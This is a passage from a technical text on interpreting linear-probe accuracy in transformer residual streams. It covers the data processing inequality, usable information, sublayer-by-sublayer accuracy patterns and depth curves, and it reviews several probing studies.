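The post state at a position is $\text{mid} + \text{MLP}(\text{norm}(\text{mid}))$, and the model's weights are the same for every input, so the mid state fully determines the post state. Let $Y$ be the label and $I$ the mutual information from the earlier discussion of Pimentel and colleagues. The information that the two states jointly contain about the label can be split up in two ways:

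$$I(Y;\text{mid},\text{post}) = I(Y;\text{mid}) + I(Y;\text{post}\mid\text{mid})$$

$$I(Y;\text{mid},\text{post}) = I(Y;\text{post}) + I(Y;\text{mid}\mid\text{post})$$

The term $I(Y;\text{post}\mid\text{mid})$ is zero, because anyone who knows the mid state can work out the post state. Setting the right-hand sides equal gives

$$I(Y;\text{post}) = I(Y;\text{mid}) - I(Y;\text{mid}\mid\text{post}) \;\le\; I(Y;\text{mid})$$

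This is the *data processing inequality*. No calculation on a vector can increase the information it contains about a label.

The same conclusion follows from putting the model's own MLP step in front of the linear probe that scores 93% on the post state of block 4. The combination is a nonlinear probe on the mid state, and it gives the same answer as the original probe on every sentence, so it also scores 93%. If two classes are equally common and a probe has error rate $e$, its input contains at least $1 - H(e)$ bits about the label, where $H(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$. The mid state of block 4 therefore contains at least 0.63 bits about the subject's number, whereas the lower bound from the linear probe's 87% accuracy on that state is only 0.44 bits.

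This is compatible with the common view that MLPs store facts. If the mid state identifies France, an MLP might write a representation of Paris. But the link between the two is in the weights, which don't vary between inputs, so a vector that identifies the country already fixes the capital. The mutual information therefore stays the same, and the MLP only makes the capital easier to read.

Attention is different because $\text{mid}_i$ depends on $\text{pre}_1$ to $\text{pre}_i$. At the first pre state, the vector at *blamed* contains no information about the subject's number, and an attention sublayer can add up to 1 bit. The full set of pre states determines the full set of mid states, so the inequality still holds over all positions together, and attention can add information at one position only by moving it there from another.

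Accuracy can also rise across an attention step without any information moving between positions. A head's attention weights depend nonlinearly on the vector at position $i$. The head could, for example, put more weight on the first token whenever two features occur together at position $i$, and so write a signal for that combination. This would change the form of information already at that position, much as an MLP does. Copying from another position is usually the simpler explanation, and for subject number at *blamed* in block 1 it is the only possible one.

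### Where the argument stops

The inequality compares two vectors at a single position, so it doesn't apply to mean-pooled vectors. Suppose each text has two tokens, and one coordinate of the mid state is $+1$ and $-1$ in positive texts but $0$ and $0$ in negative ones. The average is 0 for both classes. Now suppose an MLP adds the coordinate's absolute value to the coordinate, which takes two ReLU units (a ReLU outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise). The values in positive texts become 2 and 0, which average 1, while the average in negative texts stays 0. The MLP has added information to the average without adding any at either token. Odonnat and colleagues averaged over tokens, so the inequality doesn't apply to their post states.

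The comparison must also start from the raw mid state rather than the normalised one. The post state is the sum of the raw mid state and the MLP's output, so it can contain information about the mid state's length, which the norm removes.

Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few of many MLPs, called experts. They usually satisfy the inequality because the choice of experts depends only on that token's vector. But some models limit how many tokens each expert can process, so other tokens can affect which experts process a given token. The token's mid state alone then no longer determines its post state.

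The inequality's most important limit is that it does not constrain a linear probe's accuracy, which can rise, fall or stay level across an MLP while the mutual information stays the same.

### If all the information is always there

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved that if a transformer that reads left to right starts with random weights, different prompts produce different vectors at the last token with probability 1, and that this remains true after any finite number of training steps. The proof assumes exact arithmetic and smooth components. They also compared billions of pairs of vectors from different prompts in trained models and found no identical pairs.

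If every prompt has its own vector, the vector determines the prompt and any label that depends only on the prompt. The mutual information then equals its maximum, $H(Y)$, and the same reasoning applies to a model cut off after any block. A rough explanation for why different prompts have different vectors is that attention weights are always positive. In block 1, every head at *blamed* therefore mixes in at least a trace of the vector at *author* or *authors*, even if its weight is one in a million. In exact arithmetic, that trace is enough to distinguish the two sentences, though rounding may erase it with 16-bit numbers.

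Measured by mutual information, all the information about the subject's number that reaches the verb is there by block 1, where the probe in the invented example scores 54%. Mutual information is therefore little help in finding the layer where a property appears. A better measure accounts for how hard the information is to extract.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues proposed one in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints* (2020), and conditional probing builds on it. For a family of probes $\mathcal{V}$, the usable information in a vector $h$ is

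$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h)$$

$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h)$ is the lowest expected loss that any probe in $\mathcal{V}$ can reach, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest expected loss for probes that receive no vector. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, the difference $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h)$ is ordinary mutual information and the data processing inequality holds. The inequality can fail when $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear probes, because a linear probe applied to an MLP's output is not a linear function of the MLP's input.

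A rise in linear probe accuracy across an MLP means that the information was already at that position before the MLP ran, and that the MLP put it into a form the probe can use.

### A label that only an MLP makes readable

Suppose the pre state at some position contains a bit $a$, attention copies a second bit $b$ from another position, and the label is $a$ XOR $b$. The four combinations of $a$ and $b$ are equally common. The MLP has one hidden unit, which computes $\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ and writes the result in a separate direction.

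| $a$ | $b$ | Label | $\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ | $a+b-2\,\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last column equals the label in every row. It is also a weighted sum of three quantities in the post state, so a linear probe on that state reaches 100% accuracy.

At the mid state, the probe's only inputs are $a$ and $b$. With zero weights, logistic regression gives every case a probability of one half, so the gradient of its loss with respect to the weights is proportional to the difference between the summed vectors of the two classes. The cases with label 1, $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, add up to $(1,1)$, and so do the cases with label 0, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The gradient is therefore zero. Because the problem is convex, zero weights are the best solution, and the probe is at chance.

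Some linear boundaries do better than that. Predicting 1 whenever $a + b > 0.5$ is wrong only for $(1,1)$, so it gets three of the four cases right. Logistic regression minimises cross-entropy rather than the number of errors, so it doesn't choose this boundary. In a real training set the four cases are never exactly equally common, and a small imbalance determines the direction in which the fitted boundary tilts. Held-out accuracy can then be anywhere from 25% to 75%, although it averages about 50% over many training sets. A score of 75% on this kind of label may therefore be an accident of sampling.

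A nonlinear probe with two hidden ReLU units solves the task at the mid state. One unit computes $a+b$, and the other computes $\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$. The ReLU leaves $a+b$ unchanged because it is never negative. The model's MLP needs only the second unit because the residual stream already carries $a$ and $b$ to the post state. The table shows how the information moves through the block.

| State | Contents | Mutual information | Usable by a linear probe |
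|---|---|---|---|
| Pre | $a$ | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Mid | $a$, $b$ | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Post | $a$, $b$, $\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The first bit alone provides no information about the label, so attention supplied the full bit of mutual information. But the linear probe's accuracy doesn't rise until after the MLP, so someone who looked only at that accuracy would conclude that attention did nothing in this block.

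Labels like this occur in ordinary language. In Leung's negation task, for example, the sentiment is the XOR of whether the adjective is positive and whether *not* is present.

### A fall without any loss

Because each sublayer adds to the stream, a sublayer can lower a probe's accuracy without removing anything the probe relied on. Suppose the values along a probe's direction follow a bell curve (a Gaussian) in each class, with the same standard deviation and equally many examples. The best threshold is halfway between the two means, and accuracy is

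$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\text{gap}}{2\,\text{sd}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, "gap" is the distance between the class means and "sd" is the standard deviation. If plural sentences average $+1$ and singular ones $-1$, the gap is 2. With a standard deviation of 1, accuracy is $\Phi(1)$, or 84%.

A sublayer might then write something unrelated to the subject's number, such as the topic of the sentence, partly along the same direction. If this raises the standard deviation to 2, accuracy falls to $\Phi(0.5)$, or 69%, even though the class means, and therefore the size of the signal, have not changed.

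Accuracy falls only if a linear probe can't cancel the added variation using the rest of the stream. This variation, $n$, has a variance of 3, which raises the total from 1 to 4. If the sublayer also writes $n$ in another direction, the probe can use that direction to subtract $n$ and return to 84% accuracy. If the other direction contains only a noisy copy of $n$, with an independent error of variance 1, the best probe subtracts three quarters of that copy, leaving a total variance of 1.75 and an accuracy of about 78%.

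A sublayer that removes half the signal produces the same 69%, because a gap of 1 with a standard deviation of 1 also gives $\Phi(0.5)$. To tell the two cases apart, the researcher can project the states from before and after the sublayer onto the earlier probe's direction and compare the class means and the spread. She should also retrain the probe, since the best direction may have changed. If a nonlinear probe still does well after accuracy falls, the information is still present but harder to read.

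### Rises after MLPs in a synthetic task

The best-known result of this kind comes from *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues, 2023), which trained a small 12-block transformer on an artificial task. Each prompt names five functions and then gives six data tokens. Each function is a lookup table that replaces every data token with another of the ten possible tokens. The model writes out the result of the first function, then applies the second to that result, and so on.

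Ramesh and colleagues measured accuracy in every block after attention (the mid state) and after the MLP (the post state). In the last few blocks it rose sharply after MLPs, and it rarely rose after attention. In a single-block model, it didn't rise after attention, then jumped after the MLP. They conclude that attention selects which function to apply and the MLP applies it.

They call their method a linear probe, but it is a logit lens, because they multiplied each state by the model's own output matrix instead of training a classifier. It tests whether a state already favours the correct next token in the form the model uses for its final answer. If attention brings the function's name and the token to be replaced to the current position, both can be perfectly readable there without any change in the logit lens result.

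In the one-block model, Ramesh and colleagues found that each position attends to the name of the current function and to the data token it applies to. The model's embeddings of functions and data tokens are also close to perpendicular, so both should be easy to read from their sum. The accuracy of a trained probe for which function comes next would therefore probably rise across attention. A trained linear probe for the answer would probably still do poorly at the mid state, between attention and the MLP. Such a probe adds one score for the function and one for the token, and a sum of that kind generally can't reproduce an arbitrary lookup table, just as it can't compute XOR.

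The accuracies therefore support the claim that MLPs compute the answer, but the evidence for attention's role is the attention pattern. One caption in the appendix says that accuracy rises sharply after *attention* in models of all sizes. This is most likely a mistake, because the text beside it and the main paper both say the rise comes after the MLPs. The rise is more gradual in models with more blocks, so the contrast between attention and MLP steps is less clear in deep models.

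Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, applied the logit lens to the same three states in models that answer questions from a supplied document. At each state, they measured the similarity between the output vectors of the top token and the token the model finally produced. The change in similarity from pre to mid is attention's gain, and the change from mid to post is the MLP's.

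In one worked example, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct answers that a mosquito has two wings. The probability of the correct token rises from the mid state to the post state in several late layers, such as layer 23 for *wings* and layers 26 and 27 for *two*. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that MLPs contribute stored knowledge. But the document mentions "a pair of wings", so the MLPs may only be converting information that attention had already retrieved from it.

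The same example shows how much a fixed readout matters. Several correct words first appear in Chinese and turn into English in later layers. The Chinese word for "wings" gives a probe all the information it needs to predict the label "wings", but the logit lens counts it as a different token. A rise in the logit lens score for "wings" may therefore reflect only a translation from Chinese to English.

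### A geometric difference between the sublayers

Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, also recorded the stream before attention, after attention and after the MLP, but measured its geometry without training any probe. His measure is the *effective rank* of a prompt's vectors. He subtracts the average vector over the prompt's tokens and computes how the tokens vary together. This gives a list of variances $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ along perpendicular directions. With $p_k$ as each variance's share of the total,

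$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

If two directions share the variance equally, the effective rank is 2. If one has 90% of it and the other 10%, the effective rank is 1.38.

In multiple-choice prompts, the effective rank falls to a minimum at a layer inside the model and then rises again. At that layer, attention raised the effective rank by 5.4% on average (95% interval 1.3% to 10.6%), and the MLP lowered it by 6.6% (1.7% to 12.9%). The intervals are wide, but the directions were the same in all six combinations of two models (Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B) and three datasets.

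This measurement describes how the tokens of one prompt differ from each other, whereas a probe at the verb depends on how *different prompts* vary at one token. It therefore doesn't show that MLPs make properties easier to read by compressing the stream. Even a fall in rank across prompts could raise or lower a probe's accuracy, depending on whether the lost variation was noise or signal. The measurement also covers only one layer per model.

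Massive activations might explain part of the MLP's effect. If one of 100 perpendicular vectors of length 1 grows to length 100, the effective rank drops from 99 to about 1.1. Some MLPs enlarge a single token's vector in roughly this way. Differences in vector length don't explain everything, because when Eliasof scaled the tokens' vectors to equal length, 91% of prompts still had their minimum inside the model. Repeating the sublayer measurement with equal lengths would show how much of the MLP's effect remains.

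### Probing the update instead of the stream

A rise in probe accuracy on the stream can be hard to attribute, so some researchers probe the sublayer outputs directly. In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 8B questions with a passage that either supported or contradicted the answer the model gives from memory. They trained logistic regressions to tell the two cases apart at the last token of the prompt, with separate probes for the stream after each block, the attention output and the MLP output.

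Accuracy was at chance in the early layers for all three. It began to rise around layer 8 and peaked at layer 14, where the best probes reached about 90%. After that, accuracy declined slightly for the stream and was much lower for both updates. Llama 2 7B showed the same trend. Zhao and colleagues suggest that later sublayers add no further information about the conflict, which fits the results because the stream keeps what the middle layers added.

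It is harder to tell from this experiment which sublayer was responsible for the rise in accuracy before layer 14. Accuracy rose together for probes on the attention and MLP updates, as one would expect if attention brought in the information and the MLPs then passed on versions of it. Probing the mid states, between attention and the MLP, would show how much of each rise occurs across attention. The supporting and contradicting passages also differ in wording, so a text-only baseline would help show whether the probes detect a conflict or just an altered passage.

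*Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) reports that probing the stream and probing the updates gave approximately the same results. The paper compares ordinary probes with its main method, *circuit probing*, which searches a sublayer for a subset of neurons whose joint output sorts inputs by some variable.

At least in their first experiment, much of this agreement follows from the design. A one-block model received two numbers, $a$ and $b$, followed by a fixed final token, and had to compute $a^2 - b^2$ modulo 113. They probed at the final token. Its pre state is the same for every input, so

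$$\text{mid} = \text{constant} + \text{attention output}$$

When the pre state is the same for every input, a linear probe absorbs it into its offset $b$, so the two read points are equivalent for attention. They are no longer equivalent in a deeper block, or at a token that varies, because the pre state then differs between inputs.

The experiment also clearly shows a property becoming harder to decode across an MLP. After attention, linear and nonlinear probes decoded $a^2$ and $-b^2$ almost perfectly but failed on $a+b$ and $a-b$, which the model would need if it computed $(a+b)(a-b)$ instead. After the MLP, all the probes did worse. Lepori and colleagues conclude that attention computes the squares. But $a^2$ depends on a single input token, whose embedding may already contain the square in decodable form. Attention would then only have to copy it. A probe at the position of $a$ before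 attention would test this.

In a second experiment, an extra token indicated which of three numbers were relevant. At the mid state, linear probes decoded the relevant variables but not the irrelevant one, while nonlinear probes reliably decoded all of them. Attention had evidently moved the irrelevant variable too, but in a form that linear probes could not decode, so the experiment measured a gap between total and usable information in a trained model.

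### Why a readable update may contain nothing new

*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies linear probes to each block's update, which is the stream after the block minus the stream before it. The subtraction is meant to remove much of what earlier layers wrote. The probes were trained to recognise abstract patterns in word sequences, such as the ABBA pattern shared by *cat dog dog cat* and *oil pig pig oil*, and then tested on sequences made from entirely different words. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, where the identity of the last word was also harder to read.

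This difference is the attention output plus the MLP output, so it doesn't separate the two. And subtracting the earlier stream removes old information only if the block doesn't write it again. The MLP output, for example, is a function of the mid state, so

$$I(Y;\text{MLP output}) \le I(Y;\text{mid})$$

A probe on the MLP output can score 100% because the output repeats information already in the stream. Accuracy on the update can also differ from the change in accuracy on the stream for other reasons. In the next table, $y$ is $+1$ for plural subjects and $-1$ for singular ones, and $n$ is Gaussian variation unrelated to number. Each row shows a single direction of the stream.

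| Stream before | Update | Stream after | Accuracy on the update | Accuracy on the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y$ | $y$ | $2y$ | 100% | 100% → 100% |
| $y$ | $-y$ | $0$ | 100% | 100% → 50% |
| $n$ (sd 1) | $0.01y$ | $n + 0.01y$ | 100% | 50% → 50.4% |
| $y + n$ (sd of $n$ is 2) | $-n$ | $y$ | 50% | 69% → 100% |

In the second row, the sublayer erases the property by writing its exact negative, so a probe on the update is perfectly accurate. In the third, the update is too small to matter once added to the stream. Standardising makes this easy to miss because it enlarges a tiny update until a probe can read it as well as a large one. In the last row, the update contains nothing about the subject's number but makes it fully readable by cancelling the variation that obscured it. An attention head could do this by fetching $n$ from another position.

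Conditional probing helps with some of these cases if the researcher uses the pre state instead of the embedding as the baseline and concatenates the attention output to it. The first two rows then show no gain, because the pre state already contains $y$. The last row shows the full gain of 31 points, because the joint probe can add the two parts. The third row shows a gain of 50 points, which is correct in that the update contains something new, although hardly any of it is readable in the resulting stream. Conditional probing therefore shows whether an update contributes something new to a linear probe, while comparing stream states shows what is readable after the sublayer runs.

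### Patterns within one block

The last table lists the patterns that linear accuracy can follow within a block. It assumes probes at a single token position, only raw stream states, and accuracy differences larger than chance would produce. "Low" means near the baseline. The last column suggests a measurement to help decide between the possible interpretations. Testing whether the model later uses the property requires an intervention, such as swapping states between two inputs at a sublayer boundary.

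| Pre | Mid | Post | Readings it allows | What would narrow them down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | High | Attention brought the property from another position, or its weights made information already here readable | A nonlinear probe on the pre state: if it fails, copying is more likely |
| Low | Low | High | The MLP made information readable that this attention sublayer or an earlier one had brought | Nonlinear probes on the pre and mid states, to see where they first succeed |
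| Low | High | Low | Attention made the property readable, then the MLP cancelled it, covered it with other variation or used it to compute something else | The class means and spread along the mid-state probe's direction, before and after the MLP |
| High | Low | High | Attention obscured the property and the MLP made it readable again; the mid state must have contained it all along | A nonlinear probe on the mid state, which should succeed |
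| High | Low | Low | Attention cancelled the property or covered it, and the MLP didn't restore it | A nonlinear probe on the mid state, and the class means and spread across attention |
| High | High | Low | The MLP cancelled the property or covered it | A nonlinear probe on the post state, and the class means and spread across the MLP |
| High | High | High | The block left the property alone, or wrote it again | Conditional probing of each update, which shows no gain in either case unless the update adds something |
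| Low | Low | Low | The property is absent, too faint to detect, or present in a form that no linear probe can read | Nonlinear probes on all three states, with more training data |

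## Reading the accuracy curve over the whole depth

An accuracy curve over the whole depth of a model tends to take one of four shapes. It may rise steadily, rise early and level off, peak in the middle and then fall, or stay close to 100% throughout. Each shape has more than one possible cause, and telling the causes apart usually takes a further measurement.

### A steady rise

Alain and Bengio found that probe accuracy improved steadily with depth in ResNet-50, an image classifier with 16 residual blocks. Their probes predicted the same 1,000 object classes the network was trained to recognise. The table gives the probes' error rate on validation images after each block.

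| Blocks | Channels | Probe error after each block |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 256 | 0.94, 0.89, 0.88 |
| 4–7 | 512 | 0.87, 0.82, 0.79, 0.76 |
| 8–13 | 1,024 | 0.77, 0.69, 0.67, 0.62, 0.57, 0.51 |
| 14–16 | 2,048 | 0.41, 0.39, 0.31 |

Error rose only once, by one point, between blocks 7 and 8. Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over the image before probing, so the last probes had eight times as many inputs as the first, which could by itself lower the error. But 0.53 of the total fall of 0.63 occurred between blocks of equal width, so width can't be the main reason error fell.

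One would expect accuracy to rise with depth when the probe and the model learn the same labels. ResNet-50 ends in a linear classifier over the 1,000 classes, so training shapes the last hidden vector until a linear classifier can read the class from it. A probe there could do well just by copying the network's final layer. The training objective doesn't require each earlier block to improve the probe's accuracy, and Alain and Bengio were surprised at how regularly accuracy rose from block to block.

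A language model also ends in a linear classifier, but its classes are the possible next tokens. The subject's number at *blamed* affects that prediction only slightly, for example by making *themselves* more likely than *himself*. The last post state is also used only by the output matrix. Attention at later positions reads the pre states of each block, so the last post state at *blamed* need not contain information that matters only for later words. A probe's accuracy may therefore rise to the end if its label largely determines the next token, but there is no particular reason to expect this otherwise.

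A smooth rise in accuracy can also come from averaging sudden rises in individual sentences. Suppose information about the subject's number reaches the verb in block 2 when the subject is one word away, in block 3 when it is three words away and in block 4 when it is five. Accuracy over all the sentences then climbs gradually. The researcher can check for this by plotting a separate curve for each distance. The saved predictions also show whether the probability of the correct answer jumps or rises gradually within individual sentences.

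Alain and Bengio also used probes to find a fault in a network. They built a handwritten-digit classifier with 128 fully connected layers, too many to train normally, and added a connection that carried the input past the first half. The network then trained, but probes found no useful signal in the bypassed layers, so the first half contributed nothing to the classification.

The same fault would look different in a transformer. Each of those fully connected layers replaced its input, so a useless layer lost the signal. A transformer block that contributes nothing leaves the residual stream unchanged, so probe accuracy stays the same.

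### An early plateau

If $h_{10}$ and $h_{20}$ are the post states of blocks 10 and 20, and $u_{11}$ to $u_{20}$ are the updates of the blocks between them, then for any probe direction $w$,

$$w \cdot h_{20} = w \cdot h_{10} + \sum_{k=11}^{20} w \cdot u_k$$

When later updates barely change the stream along $w$, the probe from block 10 works just as well after block 20. This is called *persistence*. High accuracy after block 20 shows that the property is readable there, but blocks 11 through 20 may have computed nothing about it.

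The flattest curves in Li and Subramani's study of 25 models are for inflection. Linear probes scored between 0.9 and 1.0 at every layer in nearly all the models, with Turkish slightly lower. Li and Subramani describe the information as distributed uniformly across layers, which is true in the sense that probes can read it about equally well at each one. But they probed each word at its own position, and *walked* and *walk* already have different embeddings. If the residual stream carried that difference forward, it would produce most of this curve even if the blocks added nothing.

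They also probed attention outputs, averaged over the heads in each layer. In the middle layers, these probes predicted inflection less accurately than probes on the residual stream. This is consistent with inflection information persisting in the stream, which still carries it when a given attention sublayer doesn't write it again. However, averaging over heads could hide a single head that writes inflection clearly.

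A better test of what the blocks add would use words whose form doesn't settle the answer. For example, *put* in *They put it away* can be past or present. If the context before *put* reveals the tense, as in *Yesterday they put it away*, a probe at *put* starts at chance, and the curve shows the depth at which the probe can decode the tense.

### The same accuracy in a different direction

Two layers with equal probe accuracy may represent the property differently. The blocks between them may have left the representation unchanged, or moved it to another direction where a probe can read it equally well. The researcher can check by applying one layer's probe to the other layer's activations without retraining it.

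A probe can fail this test even if the direction hasn't changed. Suppose the probe from layer 10 gives plural sentences a score of +1 and singular ones −1. By layer 20, updates have added 5 to every score, so the scores are +6 and +4. The probe now labels every sentence plural and gets 50%, although a threshold of 5 would separate the classes perfectly. She should therefore also run the test keeping $w$ and refitting only the offset $b$.

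| Layer-10 probe at layer 20 | Same direction, new offset | New probe | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The old direction still works |
| 50% | High | High | The old direction still works, but the average score has shifted |
| 50% | 50% | High | The property is readable only in another direction |
| Near 0% | 50% | High | The property has changed sign along the old direction |

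(The 50% in the last row assumes that the refit changes nothing but the threshold. Reversing the sign as well would restore the accuracy.)

In practice the middle column is often between 50% and the new probe's accuracy. Later blocks may have added unrelated variation along the old direction, which a new probe can cancel by using other coordinates. If the distance between the class means along $w$ is unchanged and only the spread has grown, the original signal is still there.

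The cosine between the two probes' weight vectors is a shortcut that can mislead. Suppose two coordinates of the stream both equal $+1$ for plural and $-1$ for singular at both layers. The probes $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are then both perfect at either layer, so either can replace the other, yet their cosine is zero. A cosine should at least be compared with the cosine between two probes trained on different halves of the data at the *same* layer, which may be well below 1.

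If a researcher trains a probe on standardised activations at layer 10 and applies it at layer 20, she must keep the means and standard deviations from layer 10 to test the same direction in the raw stream. Using those from layer 20 would rescale every coordinate and change the direction.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) studied the same problem for the logit lens, which assumes that each direction means the same thing at every layer. The *tuned lens* first passes the state through a learned map for that layer,

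$$h_\ell \;\mapsto\; A_\ell h_\ell + c_\ell$$

and then applies the logit lens. Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $c_\ell$ so that the result matches the model's final prediction. If the layers all used the same directions, with nothing to correct for, the best map would be close to the identity.

The learned maps did much better than the plain logit lens. A map trained for one layer worked almost as well on neighbouring layers but worse on distant ones, and the correlations between coordinates changed similarly with depth. Belrose and colleagues call this *representational drift*. Because of it, a fixed readout can get worse with distance even when a new probe would recover the property just as easily.

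The tuned lens can't prove that a layer already contained the final answer in a rotated form, because its matrix $A_\ell$ has $d^2$ weights (about 17 million at width 4,096) and may learn to predict the output from features that merely correlate with it.

### A peak in the middle and a late fall

The last layer of a language model is often not the best one to read. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer's vectors on 32 text tasks. They used decoder models such as Pythia and Llama 3, the bidirectional model BERT, and Mamba, which has no attention. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle.

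These scores only partly measure linear decodability. The tasks include clustering and reranking, which compare the vectors directly and so depend on whatever dominates their length or direction. A trained probe can ignore much of that. Odonnat and colleagues, who trained a linear probe in every comparison, gained only about half a point by moving from the last post state to the one at 60% depth. Their tasks and models differed, but the contrast suggests that much of the middle layers' advantage in Skean and colleagues' tests comes from the geometry of the vectors.

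Skean and colleagues attribute the middle layers' advantage to *compression*, meaning that these layers discard noise but keep useful features. They measure compression by how evenly the vectors vary across directions, which is closely related to the effective rank that Eliasof used. This evenness drops sharply in the middle layers of decoder models. It changes much less in BERT, yet BERT's intermediate layers also beat its last one, so a peak in the middle can't require strong compression.

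It also isn't clear that the drop has much to do with noise. In GPT-2 Large, Li and Subramani needed 583 principal components to cover 90% of the variance in the first layer, 1 in the middle layer and 726 in the last. Inflection stayed almost perfectly readable throughout, so one component can dominate the variance while the other directions keep their content. Massive activations at the first token are a likely cause of this dominant component, since some of the probed words come first in their sentence. BERT and Llama 3.1 place a special token before the first word, and no single component dominates their middle layers in this way.

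Another explanation is that the later blocks turn an abstract description of the text into a prediction of one token. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, tested this on an artificial language. Hidden symbols expand into other symbols over three levels to produce the visible tokens, and a small transformer has to predict the last token of each sentence. During training, the middle of the network came to encode the most abstract hidden symbols, while the later half refined the prediction. The language is very simple, with eight symbols at each level, but its true hidden structure is known, which is never the case for ordinary text.

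This explanation can be checked at *admired* in *The author that the teachers admired*, where the main verb comes next and the model has to choose between forms like *is* and *are*. If the explanation is right, a probe for the subject's number should stay accurate there up to the last post state. If the curve falls late at *blamed* but not at *admired*, it probably falls at *blamed* because the number matters little for the next token there. If it falls at both, interference from other content is more likely, and the examples within one block showed that such interference doesn't necessarily mean information is lost.

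### Curves with teeth

Qiao and colleagues probed *hybrid* models, in which every second block uses ordinary full attention and the others use a substitute that needs less compute. One substitute attends only to the last 128 tokens. Another, Mamba-2, compresses all the earlier text into a running summary of fixed size. The probes again had to identify one of eight numbers hidden in a long text. The table shows linear probe accuracy after each block from the eighth onwards (chance is 12.5%).

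| After block | Hybrids' attention in this block | All full attention | 128-token hybrid | Mamba-2 hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Full | 14.5% | 39.2% | 12.5% |
| 9 | Substitute | 16.5% | 33.1% | 13.8% |
| 10 | Full | 47.7% | 76.6% | 16.7% |
| 11 | Substitute | 95.3% | 61.5% | 15.1% |
| 12 | Full | 92.8% | 75.8% | 61.7% |
| 13 | Substitute | 92.3% | 69.1% | 53.6% |
| 14 | Full | 89.6% | 85.0% | 78.2% |
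| 15 | Substitute | 86.8% | 80.2% | 69.7% |
| 16 | Full | 82.1% | 77.5% | 57.5% |
| 17 | Substitute | 78.8% | 73.7% | 51.8% |
| 18 | Full | 74.9% | 67.7% | 35.8% |

In the 128-token hybrid, accuracy rises in every full-attention block from 8 to 14 and falls in every block between them. Qiao and colleagues did not record mid states, but both kinds of block contain an MLP, so the alternation suggests that attention causes the rises. A 128-token window usually doesn't reach back to the hidden number. Mamba-2 blocks could in principle carry the number from any distance, but they produced no large rise either. Limiting full attention to roughly the last 2,000 tokens made the hybrids' predictions on long texts worse, while the same limit on the substitutes made little difference.

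Accuracy may recover after each dip for one of two reasons. The information may have stayed in the stream in a form that the linear probe couldn't decode, or the stream may have lost it and a full-attention head then copied the number again from its original position. A nonlinear probe that succeeds at the dip would show that the information had stayed.

Probe accuracy falls after block 14 in all three models, whichever kind of attention a block uses. Qiao and colleagues suggest that later layers mix the retrieved number into more abstract representations. A simpler explanation may be that the model can predict the next token without distinguishing the candidates. The eight candidates run from 31415920 to 31415927 and differ only in the last digit, and the probe reads the token just before the model would write the number. Unless the tokenizer treats all eight digits as one token, the next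 token is the same for every candidate. Probing the token just before the last digit would test this explanation, because the model then has to produce the digit that differs.

Li and Subramani found another late decline when they probed for lemmas. The accuracy of linear probes started between 0.8 and 1.0 and fell with depth in every model, most steeply in DeBERTa-v3-Large, from 0.9 to 0.3. They conclude that later layers encode word identity in an increasingly nonlinear way. Their evidence is inconsistent. They report that MLP probes did better than linear ones, but also that linear probes did better by 0.2 to 0.5 across six languages. Their MLP had only 64 hidden units to distinguish thousands of lemmas, so it was a poor test of what a nonlinear probe can recover.

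### Summarising a curve in one number

To compare many properties, researchers sometimes reduce each curve to a single depth. The best-known example is *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019), which used two such summaries. The first comes from a probe that reads a weighted average of all the layers at position $i$:

$$h_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\ell\, h_i^{(\ell)}$$

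The weights $s_\ell$ are positive and sum to one. The probe learns them along with the overall scale $\gamma$ and its own classifier. The *centre of gravity* is the average layer under these weights,

$$\sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell\, s_\ell$$

For a model with 24 blocks, equal weights give a centre of gravity of 12. A value near 12 may mean that the property is concentrated in the middle, or that the weights hardly moved from equality. Persistence makes the second case likely, because it matters little which layer the probe uses when many contain the same information. The weights also depend on the length of each layer's vectors. If one layer's vectors are ten times as long as another's and both layers get a weight of one half, the longer vectors supply about 91% of the sum.

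The second summary measures improvement instead. Let $S_\ell$ be the score of a probe at layer $\ell$. The *expected layer* weights each layer by the gain it brings:

$$E = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,(S_\ell - S_{\ell-1})}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (S_\ell - S_{\ell-1})}$$

Here is the calculation for an invented five-point curve.

| Layer | Accuracy | Gain | Layer × gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | | |
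| 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| **Sum** | | **0.35** | **0.65** |

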